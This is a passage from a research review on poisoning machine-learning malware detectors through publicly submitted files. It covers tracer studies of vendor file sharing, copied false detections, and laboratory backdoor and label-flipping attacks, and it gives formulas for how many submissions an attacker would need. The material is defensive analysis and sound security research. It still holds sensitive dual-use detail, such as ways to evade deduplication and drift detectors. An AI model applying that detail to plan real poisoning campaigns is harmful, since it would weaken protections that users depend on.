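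Vendors' own figures are harder to compare. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before, based on Kaspersky Security Network data from November 2024 to October 2025. The 12.9 million files that Gen Digital's engine detected in 2021 come to about 35,000 a day. Differences in customers and products could explain some of this gap. Counting methods could explain more, because a file that turns up on ten days might count ten times in a daily average but only once in a yearly total.

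Public malware collections are much smaller than VirusTotal. MalShare's *Platform Statistics* listed 10.8 million samples in September 2026, after almost thirteen years of collecting. VirusTotal receives about that many files in five days. The same number of uploads would therefore make up a far larger share of MalShare than of VirusTotal.

These newer totals are not broken down by malware family, but EMBER2024's malware is concentrated in a few families, which suggests that the pattern persists.

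## Tracer experiments: files sent in to see where they go

The measurements in the previous section show which files arrive at a vendor or a multi-scanner, but not where they go next. Researchers have studied this by sending in tracers, harmless files that they can recognise later. Some tracers contact their makers when anyone runs them, and researchers follow others by watching for antivirus engines to start flagging them. These experiments show how quickly a file, or a wrong verdict about it, can spread from one company to many others, but none of them followed a file into a training set.

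### One tracer for each of 30 services

Galloway and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented the most detailed of these experiments in February 2026. They submitted a separate tracer to each of 30 services that accept files from the public for free. The services were antivirus companies, sandbox operators and threat-intelligence platforms, which collect and share information about attacks.

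The tracer imitated a keylogger, malware that records what people type, but did not store or send any keystrokes. The researchers made it look suspicious because they expected vendors to filter out files that seemed harmless. Each time the program ran, it sent the researchers' server a random identifier and a scrambled description of the machine. It also saved a new copy of itself that carried the identifier of that run. If another organisation then ran the copy, the researchers could link that run to the earlier one. They limited the chain to five generations so that the copies would not multiply indefinitely.

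Recipients ran 20 of the 30 tracers, almost always within 30 minutes of submission. The paper also gives the number as 21, and two of those tracers appeared in only one of its two kinds of log. According to the conference slides by Galloway and colleagues, the first run typically came within five minutes.

The researchers counted 1,033 runs in this round, nearly all of them from a few submissions. The slides give a total of 1,600, with no explanation for the difference. The paper reports 1,827 runs across all three rounds of the study, which used 90 tracers.

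| Where the researchers submitted the tracer | Runs that followed | Organisations the service passed files to (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence platform 1 | 507 | 37 |
| Threat-intelligence platform 2 | 235 | 15 |
| Sandbox service 1 | 102 | 17 |
| Antivirus company 1 | 84 | 14 |
| Threat-intelligence platform 3 | 45 | 16 |
| Antivirus company 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 15 other services | 24 in total | No more than 2 each |
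| 9 other services | 0 | None observed |

The first platform never ran the tracer itself, but other organisations took it from the platform's public feed of files, which led to about half of all the runs. The 507 runs came from fewer than 507 organisations, because many of them ran the file or its copies repeatedly.

The researchers count five of the 30 services (17%) as sharing what they extracted from the tracers. Three others appear to have passed a file to one or two organisations. Antivirus companies mostly took files from the platforms without giving any back. The exception was one company that regularly sent the tracers to a platform, usually after about two days. Each time, this set off a new burst of runs elsewhere.

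Galloway and colleagues identify four central vendors. Three both receive files from others and pass files on. The fourth is the first platform, which they include because its feed supplies so many others. They also call the second platform central in another passage, so the category is a little loose. The five busiest submissions account for 94% of the runs, so where an outsider submits a file greatly affects how far it travels.

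About half of the file's runs took place more than three days after submission, and organisations were still running it for the first time after four weeks. Deleting a planted file from a platform after three days would therefore not stop it from spreading.

### Identifying who ran a file

The tracers did not send back the name of the company that ran them, so the researchers had to work it out. Twelve services published reports on the tracers they had run, and the identifiers in those reports tied 122 runs to a service with certainty. The paper gives this share as 25%, but 122 is only about 12% of the 1,033 runs.

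Two doctoral students then tried to identify more runs from the network addresses and machine descriptions. They first worked separately, and their answers agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Together, the reports and the students' work identified 55% of the runs.

For the remaining runs, the researchers used software that grouped runs from similar machines and networks. The full data formed 62 groups, 19 of which belonged to known vendors. On runs whose vendor was already known, the software scored 0.86 on a similar scale. It split one vendor into two groups six times but never merged two vendors. Because some of the 43 unknown groups may also belong to the same organisation, the researchers treat 43 as an approximate upper limit on the number of unknown organisations. Some of these groups connected through services that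 hide a user's location, so it is hard to tell which country they were in or whether they were companies.

These errors matter more for the map of who shares with whom than for the total number of runs, because every run still came from a machine that had a working copy of the file. The researchers gave the vendors pseudonyms to protect their private relationships, so nobody else can compare the first platform's behaviour with its published sharing terms.

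### Between a sandbox and a training set

The tracer's message looks the same whether a vendor ran the file to write a detection rule, produce a report for a customer or label the file for training. A missing message is not much more informative. Seven of the ten tracers that sent no message had gone to antivirus companies, and the vendor list shows no runs for submissions to Microsoft or Bitdefender. Those companies may have examined the file without running it, or run it on a machine with no internet connection. The second platform's website confirmed that the platform had received its tracer but not run it.

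Galloway and colleagues collected some evidence about labels by looking up tracers on VirusTotal, where between 31 and 35 of the 72 engines flagged them as malicious. EMBER2024 labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated engines flag it, so it would almost certainly have labeled these harmless tracers malicious. The mistake is understandable because the researchers had built the tracers to look like a keylogger.

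In another round of the study, the researchers put WinRAR, a popular file-compression program, inside a packer, a wrapper that compresses and encrypts a program. Between 31 and 40 engines flagged the packed file, a less excusable result than the previous one. The wrapper also contacted the researchers' server, so packing may not have been the only cause. In a separate round, recipients ran packed keyloggers 35% less often than unpacked ones, even though more engines flagged the packed ones. Many engines evidently reach a verdict without first running the file in a sandbox.

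Many vendors would probably have given the tracers a usable label. It is unknown whether the tracers also survived deduplication and sampling, but a vendor could easily check by searching its training data for the files' hashes, all of which the researchers know. The researchers contacted all 30 services about their findings and heard back from 17, but do not report any vendor making this check.

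The results also apply mainly to the malicious class. To study how ordinary-looking files such as the 30 programs in the toy case travel, researchers would need tracers that no engine flags.

### Earlier decoys

Researchers had sent decoy files to public sandboxes long before this, mostly to learn whether malware could recognise a sandbox and hide its behaviour there. In *Your Sandbox is Blinded*, Yoshioka, Hosobuchi and colleagues (2011) studied how decoys affect public services that run files for any user. In a follow-up, *On the Power of Decoy Injection*, Kasama, Orii and colleagues found that even a sandbox without an internet connection could reveal its characteristics through the analysis reports the service published.

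*SandPrint* (2016) submitted a profiling program to 20 public analysis services. A classifier trained on the results could reliably tell sandboxes from ordinary computers, and it also worked on commercial security appliances that had contributed no training data. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) reports running probe programs on seven platforms through their public submission forms. VirusTotal ran the probes in seven different sandbox systems.

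These studies confirm that public services have run strangers' programs for well over a decade. They also show a weakness in using sandboxes to label files. Galloway and colleagues searched 90 days of VirusTotal uploads and found 874 files containing the internet addresses of three sandbox machines the team had observed, probably so that the malware could avoid running there. A vendor that labels files by their sandbox behaviour could mistake such malware for goodware.

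All of these decoys went in through public forms or websites, so they do not test what happens to a file that an antivirus product takes from a customer's computer. For that route, the evidence is still the vendors' own documents, such as Microsoft's statement that its cloud service can run files that Defender sends.

### Kaspersky's fake detections

In 2010 Kaspersky tested whether other companies copied its verdicts. According to Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing*, the company created 20 clean files and added fake detections for ten of them to its own product. It then uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal repeatedly over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files.

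Kaspersky was repeating an experiment by a German computer magazine. The magazine had made one clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it.

Later accounts sometimes confuse the two. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, credits the magazine with the ten files. Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, a follow-up co-written with an ESET researcher, gives no numbers. When Kaspersky (2015) denied allegations that it later sabotaged competitors, it described a single experiment with 20 harmless files, which matches its original account.

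"Up to 14" is a maximum, and the original account gives neither an average nor the results for the ten files without a fake detection. Those results would have shown how many engines flagged such files independently. Kaspersky conceded that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious traits.

ESET, a Kaspersky competitor whose product had not flagged the files, was unimpressed. Its *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) pointed out that several vendors had detected only one or two of the files, and that one vendor had merely called them "suspicious" in its online scanner. ESET also argued that a VirusTotal report is a snapshot, so it may show a verdict that a vendor has accepted for now and will remove after an analyst has looked at the file.

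ESET's reply also mentioned that a journalist, Larry Seltzer, had apparently found at least two products that flagged a "hello world" program made with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET wondered whether some vendor had written a heuristic in response to the fake detections. That would be more serious than copying, because the experiment would have changed the verdict on a program that nobody had submitted, as a successful poisoning attack on a model would. But the products may have flagged such programs before the experiment.

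### Panda's test file and Dr.Web's clean files

A better-documented case of copying happened by accident the same year. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* describes a harmless file that the company published in March 2010 and deliberately flagged as malicious so that customers could check their connection to its cloud scanner. Symantec's reputation system soon flagged the file as suspicious because it was rare. On 20 March, Kaspersky's engine misidentified it as Bredolab, a malware family.

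Other engines then began to use the same wrong name. Kaspersky's full label ended in "djl", which marked a particular variant, and Fortinet and Quick Heal used those letters too. The two companies are unlikely to have chosen the same wrong family and the same three letters independently. By 15 May, more than 20 engines besides Panda's flagged the file, most of them as Bredolab. Kaspersky removed its detection by early June, after Panda had published the story.

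By 26 March, 16 days after Panda's first recorded detection, five engines besides Panda's had flagged the file, probably enough to pass EMBER2024's threshold. Waiting for better labels would not have helped, because the number of false detections kept growing for two months. A delay helps when engines correct their mistakes independently, but it can make the labels worse when engines copy each other.

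Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test some years before 2015. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that Dr.Web sent two slightly modified clean files to an antivirus testing laboratory and told it they were clean. The laboratory replied that seven products flagged them. A week later, half of the products did, although Dr.Web itself had never flagged them.

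The first seven detections cannot have come from copying Dr.Web, and may have been ordinary mistakes about unfamiliar files. The later increase looks more like vendors copying each other. But Sharov did not name the products or publish any data, so his account is weaker evidence than Panda's dated list.

Sharov thought a company that analysed every file itself would never make this mistake. In a comment on the article, Kurt Wismer objected that companies that work together should divide the labour, and that files already classified by a reputable competitor are among the least likely to be misclassified. Kaspersky and ESET eventually took a middle position in their joint post, calling multi-scanners useful for comparison and as a first step in analysis, but not a substitute for checking samples.

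### A copied verdict and a received file

A company can copy a verdict without having the file. Its product can then block that exact file by its hash, but a model that learns from file contents can't train on it. A company can also receive a file that others have wrongly flagged, analyse it properly and train on it with the correct label. A false verdict therefore corrupts such a model's training data only if the company has the file, adopts the verdict as its label and selects the file for training.

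VirusTotal used to send flagged files to the vendors that had missed them, which made the first two steps more likely to happen together. *Nepenthes Honeypots based Botnet Detection* (2013) describes this practice and adds that vendors also received files their own engines had caught only with a generic rule or heuristic. Kaspersky's fake detection would therefore have caused VirusTotal to send the clean file to Kaspersky's competitors, along with a reason to consider it malicious.

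Galloway and colleagues could distinguish sharing of the tracer file from sharing of its web address, because running the file sent a distinctive request that looking up the address did not. They found that vendors shared the addresses much more widely than the files. The most widely shared addresses received more than 100 lookups a day in the first week, over 20 times the number of runs. Most of those lookups would not have given the organisations making them a file to train on.

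After one submission to a threat-intelligence platform, the shared information still led the registrar to suspend the researchers' domain on the eleventh day. The registrar cited a blocklist that included the domain, and the researchers found the hash of a copy of their tracer on the same list.

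## Laboratory experiments: how much poisoned data is needed

The tracer experiments followed files as far as vendors' sandboxes. Laboratory poisoning studies start later, with the planted files already in a training set. Researchers train their own detector with and without those files and compare the results. In seven such studies, published between 2020 and September 2026, successful attacks needed to poison from less than 0.01% to about 7.5% of the training set. Those percentages do not show how many files an attacker would have to submit. No study trained a commercial detector on planted files.

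### Harmless files that share a pattern

Several later studies compare their results with those that Severi and colleagues published in 2020. Severi's team used the EMBER dataset, which supplies 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. EMBER describes each program with 2,351 numbers, called features, such as the file's size. The researchers gave some harmless programs the same eight feature values and kept their benign labels.

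When these programs made up 1% of the training set (6,000 programs), the model recognised fewer than 3% of the malicious files that carried the combination, while a clean model had caught all of them. At 0.25% (1,500 programs), the poisoned model still missed more than half. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

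This attacker knew the model, its features and its training data, and could edit the features as plain numbers. Severi and colleagues then removed these advantages. An attacker who has to keep a real program working could safely change only 17 features. If the attacker also had to design the pattern using a different model from the victim's, the poisoned detector recognised about 55% of the marked malware. In the hardest case, the attacker also saw only a fifth of the training data and chose a pattern that blended in with ordinary files. The detector then recognised about 89% of the marked malware at a poisoning rate of 1%, and about 60% at 4%.

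At the same 1% poisoning rate, the share of marked malware that escaped detection ranged from over 97% to about 11%, depending on what the attacker knew and could change, so a poisoning rate means little without those conditions.

*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a narrower attack, meant to get one marked malicious file past the detector while the detector kept catching the rest of its family. The researchers also planted harmless files in EMBER, choosing ones that resembled the target. The target escaped detection completely once the planted files made up 7.5% of the training set on average, and just under 4% in the best case. The researchers say a real attacker would need a few million files, which fits a vendor with tens of millions of training files (7.5% of 40 million is three million).

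Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) needed a much lower rate in *Jigsaw Puzzle*. They reasoned that a malware author wants to protect only their own malware, so the trigger should work only in combination with traits that the author's files already share. They planted about 100 harmless apps in a training set of roughly 100,000 Android apps, or 0.1%. For ten malware families, 74% to 98% of the files with the trigger passed as benign. The trigger also protected 9% to 66% of malware from other families, so it was only partly selective.

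In those tests the attacker had all the training data and a copy of the victim's model design. When the attacker had a tenth of the data, success rates ranged from 49% to 95% for the three malware families that the researchers retested.

The selective design was meant to make the backdoor harder to find. Yang, Chen and colleagues first applied an existing test, which learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their responses, to backdoors made with Severi and colleagues' stealthiest method. The test scored 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They report that it did not detect their own backdoor. A vendor could run such a test without knowing which files an attacker had planted, so its failure on the newer attack removes a useful check.

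### Files with false labels

Attackers can also plant files that antivirus engines misjudge. *Trust Under Siege*, by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, describes a method called AndroVenom. It alters harmless Android apps so that engines flag them, but doesn't change the features that a research model uses. The model then learns to treat ordinary app features as signs of malware.

The researchers first tried to weaken the detector as a whole. They labeled 328 harmless apps as malicious in a training set of almost 33,000 apps, or 1%, and tested five models with the threshold set to allow false positives on 0.1% of harmless apps. A neural network's detection rate fell from 55% to 43%, but even without poisoning, its rate varied by more than 13 percentage points between runs. The other four models lost less than four points each. When the threshold allowed 1% false positives, none of the five lost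 more than about two points.

Targeting a single app took far fewer entries. Lan and colleagues added five variants of TikTok, labelled malicious, which made up 0.015% of the training set. At the looser threshold, the five models wrongly flagged the real TikTok in 80% to 100% of runs. At the stricter one, two models never flagged it, and one of those did not flag it even with 1,000 variants. A vendor would probably choose the stricter threshold, because a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 wrong detections per million harmless files. The five variants were only rows of feature values, so the test does not show that five working apps would have the same effect.

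*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, tested attacks that make detectors miss malware and attacks that make them flag harmless programs, using real antivirus engines to set the labels. The researchers altered 30 malicious and 30 harmless Windows programs until the combined verdict of 13 engines was wrong, and made near-copies of each. They added these to a training set of about 169,000 files and trained eight research detectors of different designs. With 100 planted files per target, the detectors misjudged the original programs in 92% of cases on average.

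The paper's headline figure of 0.06% is the share of the training set planted for one target. But the researchers poisoned the set for all 60 targets at once, using about 6,000 files, or 3.7% of the total. A separate test with one target at a time better supports the low figure. In that test, 100 planted files made all eight detectors accept the WannaCry ransomware, and another 100 made all eight flag part of Kaspersky's scanner. Five planted files were enough to fool four detectors about WannaCry and six about the scanner.

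Yang, Wang and colleagues also tried six defences against poisoning. Under the most effective one, the average success rate was still 82%.

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to disguise malware, then added some of the disguised files to a training set, labeled as benign. When those files made up 0.5% of the set, the share of other disguised files that escaped detection rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The model's score on ordinary files did not change.

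This result comes from an unusual model, trained on malware from only 17 families. Košťál and Jureček think it had overfitted, meaning it had learned the quirks of its training files too closely. It recognised only 28% of the malware in their other, more varied collection. The clean model trained on that second collection already missed 72.9% of disguised files, which left less room for poisoning to increase the share missed.

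The researchers chose what share of the added files to mislabel. When they labelled 90% or more correctly, the added files generally made both detectors better at catching disguised malware. With 80% correct, the narrow model got worse, but the more varied one still improved. A vendor whose normal labelling catches most disguised malware might therefore benefit from receiving such files, even if the sender meant harm.

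### A detector with human review

A malware classifier can work alongside a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike those in the training set for analysts to examine. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested whether planted harmless files could help malware get past both. In most of their tests, analysts could examine the 500 most unusual files. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the marked malware benign and the drift detector did not rank it among those 500.

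When the malware was changed the most, the classifier alone accepted 87% to 100% of the marked files after training on planted files. But a classifier trained without planted files accepted 95% to 100% of malware with the same changes, so the planted files added little. They helped the attacker more when fewer features could be changed. On Android apps, where the attacker could change at most 50 features, the success rate rose from about 72% to about 87% after the attacker planted 4,000 files.

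Planting more files sometimes made it harder to fool both models at once. Two of the drift detectors compress each file into a short list of numbers and learn to reconstruct the file from it. When many planted files sit close to typical harmless files in this compressed form, the detector has to spread them out to tell them apart. Marked malware then ends up further from the harmless files and looks unusual again. The effect was stronger in the smaller of the two detectors.

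The table gives the main result of each study. Where a study tested several kinds of attacker, it shows the strongest.

| Study | What the attacker knows | Training set | Planted files | Class they enter | Who sets the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | The model, its features and its data | 600,000 | 6,000 (1%) | Benign | The normal process, assumed correct | Under 3% of marked malware detected |
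| Shapira and colleagues | Harmless files that resemble the target | EMBER | Under 4% at best, 7.5% on average; 24,000 to 45,000 files if they used all 600,000 | Benign | The normal process, assumed correct | Target malware never detected |
| Yang, Chen and colleagues | The model's design and all its data | About 100,000 | About 100 (0.1%) | Benign | The normal process, assumed correct | 74% to 98% of the chosen family's marked malware passed |
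| Lan and colleagues | Which parts of an app the model ignores | Almost 33,000 | 5 (0.015%) | Malicious | The researchers, imitating engines | TikTok flagged in 80% to 100% of runs at the looser threshold, 0% to 90% at the stricter one |
| Košťál and Jureček | How public detectors judge a file | 17 malware families plus harmless files | 0.5%, with no count given alongside the result | Benign | The researchers, imitating another detector's mistakes | Evasion up from 26.1% to 92.8% |
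| Yang, Lie and Papernot | A tenth of the training data | About 35,000 (Windows) or 82,000 (Android) after balancing the classes | 100 to 1,000 (0.3% to 2.8%) or 500 to 4,000 (0.6% to 4.7%) | Benign | Analysts, assumed correct | 87% to 100% of marked malware passed the classifier, but a clean classifier did little better |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Only the engines' verdicts | About 169,000 | 100 per target (0.06%), about 6,000 in all (3.7%) | Both | 13 antivirus engines | 92% of targets misjudged |

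### Why a small share can be enough

The poisoning rate is the planted share of the whole training set, but most of that set has little effect on how a model treats one rare pattern. If m planted files and c ordinary malicious files contain the pattern, how the model classifies files with that pattern depends largely on the planted share of those files, m/(m + c), and much less on the poisoning rate.

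Suppose an attacker plants 1,500 files that share a pattern in a training set of 600,000 files, or 0.25% of the set. If 100 malicious files also have the pattern, the planted files make up 94% of the examples of it. If 50,000 malicious files have it, the planted files make up 3%, and the model will probably treat the pattern as it did before.

Severi and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. Planted files form a dense cluster in one part of the data, and the model adjusts its boundary between harmful and harmless files to fit them. The planted files shift this boundary most easily where there are few other files nearby, or where the model's confidence was already low.

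An attack on a detector's overall accuracy lacks this advantage, because the planted files have to outweigh ordinary files everywhere. That would explain why 328 mislabelled apps barely affected most of the models in *Trust Under Siege*, while five entries could change the verdict on TikTok.

Clustering can also defeat a filter that compares each file with its neighbours. Lan and colleagues tried a defence that removes a training file if the most similar files have a different label. It did not reliably stop the attack on TikTok, because the variants' closest neighbours were other variants with the same false label. With some models, the defence also reduced detection so much that a vendor could hardly use it.

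Experiments on language models have found that the number of planted files matters more than the rate, and the same could be true of malware detectors if the pattern stays rare as the training set grows. The malware studies don't show whether it is, because they mostly varied the number of planted files in a set of fixed size, which also changes the rate. In a training set of 100 million, the five TikTok entries would have to become 15,000 if the rate matters, but five might still be enough if the number does.

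*Trust Under Siege* compares training-set sizes only for attacks on overall accuracy. Poisoning 1% of an 800-app training set lowered the neural network's detection by about 20 points, compared with 12 points for the larger set. The results varied widely between runs, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that poisoning the same percentage does more harm in a larger training set.

### How the assumptions compare with real intake

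The studies assume that the planted files have already passed collection and filtering, and Yang, Wang and colleagues state that their results depend on the victim collecting the files. Vendor documents do not support the assumption that this happens automatically. EMBER2024 kept less than 0.4% of the files that arrived at VirusTotal. At that rate, an attacker who needed 100 files in a training set would have to submit about 25,000.

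The planted files in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* were lightly altered copies of their targets. EMBER2024's selection rules would probably have dropped many of them, while OPSWAT's hash comparison would normally keep them. The same attack could therefore fail at one vendor and succeed at another because of a routine step that neither designed as a defence.

Yang, Lie and Papernot assumed that every file the vendor added at retraining came from the attacker. They did this to isolate the effect of poisoning, but no vendor takes in files this way. The planted files still made up less than 5% of the training set, because they joined a larger set of older files. But the experiment added no ordinary new files, so it cannot show how much they would weaken the attack.

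In the same study, analysts check every added file and label it correctly. Vendors send analysts only selected files, so it is realistic to assume a limited review budget but not a check of every training file.

The source of the labels matters more for some attacks than for others. An attack that plants harmless files needs only correct labels, which an engine, a sandbox or an analyst could supply, and a vendor that collects goodware from sources open to strangers. Elastic and CrowdStrike document a narrow opening of this kind: they add corrected false positives to their training data. This opening would admit far fewer files than the thousands that Severi and colleagues planted.

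Attacks with false labels depend on engines making a mistake that nobody corrects. Research datasets such as EMBER2024 take their labels directly from engines. Vendors such as OPSWAT and Kaspersky also use other evidence, which could be wrong in the same way but gives them a chance to notice an engine's mistake. Lan and colleagues target anyone who builds a detector from public files and treats the engines' consensus as the truth. They do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions.

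Commercial vendors do not usually publish the exact features their models use, so an attacker would know less than the strongest attackers in the table. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* avoids this problem because it needs only the engines' verdicts. Yang, Wang and colleagues also criticise AndroVenom on this point, because it relies on a part of each app that common research models ignore, and a detector that read that part could find the alteration.

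The best-supported assumption is that vendors regularly retrain on new files, as Microsoft and CrowdStrike say they do. But the studies' main results come from one round of poisoning, so they do not show whether the effect would survive later retraining, as the vendor adds clean files and perhaps drops the planted ones.

### Tests on commercial products

Researchers tested commercial products by having them scan altered files. The results show how easily someone can change the products' current verdicts, but not whether training on the files would change the products.

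Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 of their altered apps to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, by an average of 13 out of 62 engines. As a control, they unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 apps without the alteration, and no engine flagged any. Thirteen detections would probably satisfy EMBER2024's rule of five unrelated engines, so the false labels could enter a dataset built with that rule. To avoid polluting public data, they marked the 160 uploads as synthetic and later asked VirusTotal to delete them, which it did promptly.

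They ran a larger test offline with nine commercial Android products. At least one product flagged each of the 19,067 altered apps that the researchers managed to install.

Some engines on VirusTotal missed much of the disguised malware that Košťál and Jureček made, but most of the leading products detected it fairly well. For their poisoning experiment, Košťál and Jureček assumed that the labelling process had misjudged every added file. A vendor that took its labels from the stronger engines would probably have labelled many of those files correctly.

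*Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested the 13 engines, which included Microsoft Defender, Kaspersky and ESET, one at a time. They accepted altered malware as harmless in 83% to 99% of attempts. Making them flag harmless programs was harder. The method worked on ten engines, with an average success rate of 86%, but the researchers found no effective alteration for the other three. The poisoning experiment labeled a file malicious if any engine flagged it, which made it hard to pass malware off as benign but easy to get a harmless program into the malicious class.

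Yang, Wang and colleagues then sent 30 altered files of each kind to VirusTotal. The harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26, enough for most labelling rules to classify them as malicious. The malware fell from 52 detections to 29, so those rules would still have labelled it correctly. The researchers think that altering the malware for more engines could reduce detections further, but have not shown that detections would reach zero.

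## Estimating the share an outsider could control

Researchers in a laboratory study choose what share of the training set to poison, but a real attacker can choose only how many files to submit. The vendor's pipeline then determines what share of the training set those files make up. No vendor has published that share, so any estimate has to combine measured file volumes with guesses about filtering.

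### Share of what

An attacker's "share" could mean their fraction of the files a vendor receives, the files it stores, one model's training set, or the training files that resemble the attacker's target. The same attacker can have a large share by one measure and almost none by another.

Suppose someone uploads 10,400 near-identical files to VirusTotal every day for 30 days. At the volumes of late 2021, those 312,000 files would be about 1% of the new files that month. They would be about 0.013% of VirusTotal's whole corpus, which already held over 2.4 billion files, according to *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*. When Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024, they dropped near-copies of any file they had already picked that week. Under that rule, about five of the uploads, one per week, could enter a training set of 2.6 million files, or 0.0002% of the set.

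Now suppose someone else uploads 360 harmless programs over a year that share only one rare pattern. They are about one in a million of the new files. If they all enter a training set of 600,000 files, they make up 0.06% of it. But if only 40 other files in the set have the pattern, the planted programs make up 90% of the files with it. A targeted attack depends mostly on the share of files with the pattern, not the share of the whole set.

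The relevant training set may also be much smaller than a vendor's total collection. *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) lists separate Microsoft classifiers for particular file types and for business customers. EMBER2024's training set has 1,560,000 32-bit Windows programs but only 26,000 Linux programs. To control 0.06% of each group, an attacker would need to plant about 940 Windows files or 16 Linux files. The poisoning studies described above tested Windows and Android detectors, so they don't show whether 16 files would affect a Linux detector.

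### From files submitted to a share

Let n be the number of files the attacker submits, q the pass rate, and N the number of other files in the training set. The planted share is

f = nq / (N + nq)

The pass rate is a product of the rates at each stage:

q = q(collection) × q(labelling) × q(deduplication) × q(sampling)

Each rate applies only to files that passed the earlier stages. If a vendor collects 80% of the attacker's files, gets a usable label for half of those, keeps a quarter of the labelled files after removing duplicates and samples a tenth of what remains, then q is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.01. If the attacker needs files in the benign class, only files labelled benign count.

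A low pass rate does not necessarily mean a low share, because the vendor filters ordinary files too. If M ordinary files arrive and a fraction p of them enter the training set, then N = Mp and

f = nq / (Mp + nq)

When q equals p, both cancel out and f = n/(M + n), the attacker's share of the incoming stream. A vendor that trains on a random tenth of its intake therefore reduces the number of planted files by 90% but leaves their share unchanged. This would help if the number matters more than the share. To reduce the share, a filter has to remove planted files at a higher rate than ordinary ones.

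EMBER2024 kept 50,500 files a week. VirusTotal received about 7.2 million new files a week in late 2021, so the dataset kept roughly 0.7% of that volume. The earlier figure of less than 0.4% was based on all submissions, including repeats. Much of the reduction comes from random sampling up to a quota, which leaves the share of files planted by an attacker about the same.

N also includes files from earlier periods. Because EMBER2024 has the same number of files for each week, someone who supplied 10% of one week's files would have supplied only 0.19% of the 52-week training set. If a vendor discards old data sooner, a burst of planted files makes up more of the set but stays in it for less time.

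### Two worked examples

VirusTotal received an average of 1,028,370 new files a day in the month when van Liebergen and colleagues collected every report. If N ordinary files enter the training data each day, along with a fraction q of the attacker's files, the attacker must submit n = fN / (q(1 − f)) files a day to control a share f of the new data. With N equal to the VirusTotal average and q = 1, a 1% share takes about 10,400 files a day. This is a lot for one person, but the berbew family alone accounted for about five times as many. If q is below 1, using the same N assumes a hypothetical vendor that adds about a million ordinary files to its training data every day.

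The other example uses a training set of 600,000 files, the same size as EMBER's. A 0.06% share of it is about 360 files.

| | q = 1 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily submissions needed for 1%, with 1,028,370 other files a day | 10,400 | 104,000 | 1.04 million |
| Share from 10,400 submissions a day | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Total submissions needed for 0.06% of 600,000 files | 360 | 3,600 | 36,000 |
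| Share from 360 submissions | 0.06% | 0.006% | 0.0006% |

At a pass rate of 0.01, the attacker in the first example would have to upload as many new files as everyone else combined, and VirusTotal would almost certainly notice. The attacker in the second example would need 36,000 files, which over a year is about 100 a day, or 0.01% of the new files on VirusTotal.

No public source gives q for a commercial detector. The three values in the table only show how much the answer depends on it.

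The 0.06% rate comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues, who planted 100 files per target in a training set of about 169,000. Applying that rate to 600,000 files is valid only if an attack's success depends on the rate. If success depends on the number of planted files instead, 100 might still be enough.

The choice makes a bigger difference for larger training sets. Harang and Rudd (2020) released SOREL-20M, a dataset of nearly 20 million Windows files from the vendors Sophos and ReversingLabs. At that size, a 0.06% share would be 12,000 files, and an attacker with a pass rate of 0.01 would have to submit 1.2 million. For a model trained on 100 million files, about the number of rows Microsoft mentions for one of its models, the attacker would need 60,000 planted files and six million submissions.

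### Removing near-copies

Removing near-copies is the best-documented step that can lower q. Joyce and colleagues compared files using TLSH, a hash that gives similar files similar values, and discarded any file whose TLSH distance from one they had already picked was 30 or less. They cite a false positive rate of 0.00181% at that threshold, so the rule should rarely discard unrelated files. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) used the same threshold to build its dataset.

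The same step also lowers N, which can help an attacker. In the 2021 VirusTotal data, about 220 million files shared 17.4 million structural hashes. If that ratio held for a single day, a vendor that kept one file per hash would reduce a million new files to about 81,000. It would keep only one of an attacker's 10,400 near-copies, or about 0.001% of the total. But if the attacker's files all had different structures, the vendor would keep all 10,400, and their share would rise from 1% to about 11%.

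That 11% is an extreme case. Copies accumulate over a year, so deduplication would remove a smaller share of one day's files, and making thousands of distinct programs every day is much harder than copying one. Still, a vendor that tests deduplication only on repetitive files would overestimate how much protection it gives.

A vendor can also group similar files without deleting any, then limit how many it takes from each group. Grouping is feasible at VirusTotal's scale. Van Liebergen and colleagues sorted 235 million files by a single shared feature in 15 hours, although the more elaborate methods they tried could not keep up with the feed. VirusTotal also provides daily groups based on its structural hash. Kaspersky already groups its incoming files, but *AI under Attack*, a 2019 company white paper by Chistyakov and Andreev, does not mention a limit per group.

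### Limits per submitter and weighting by prevalence

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends preventing a small number of users or internet addresses from supplying much of a model's training data. A company can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each additional example from the same user less weight.

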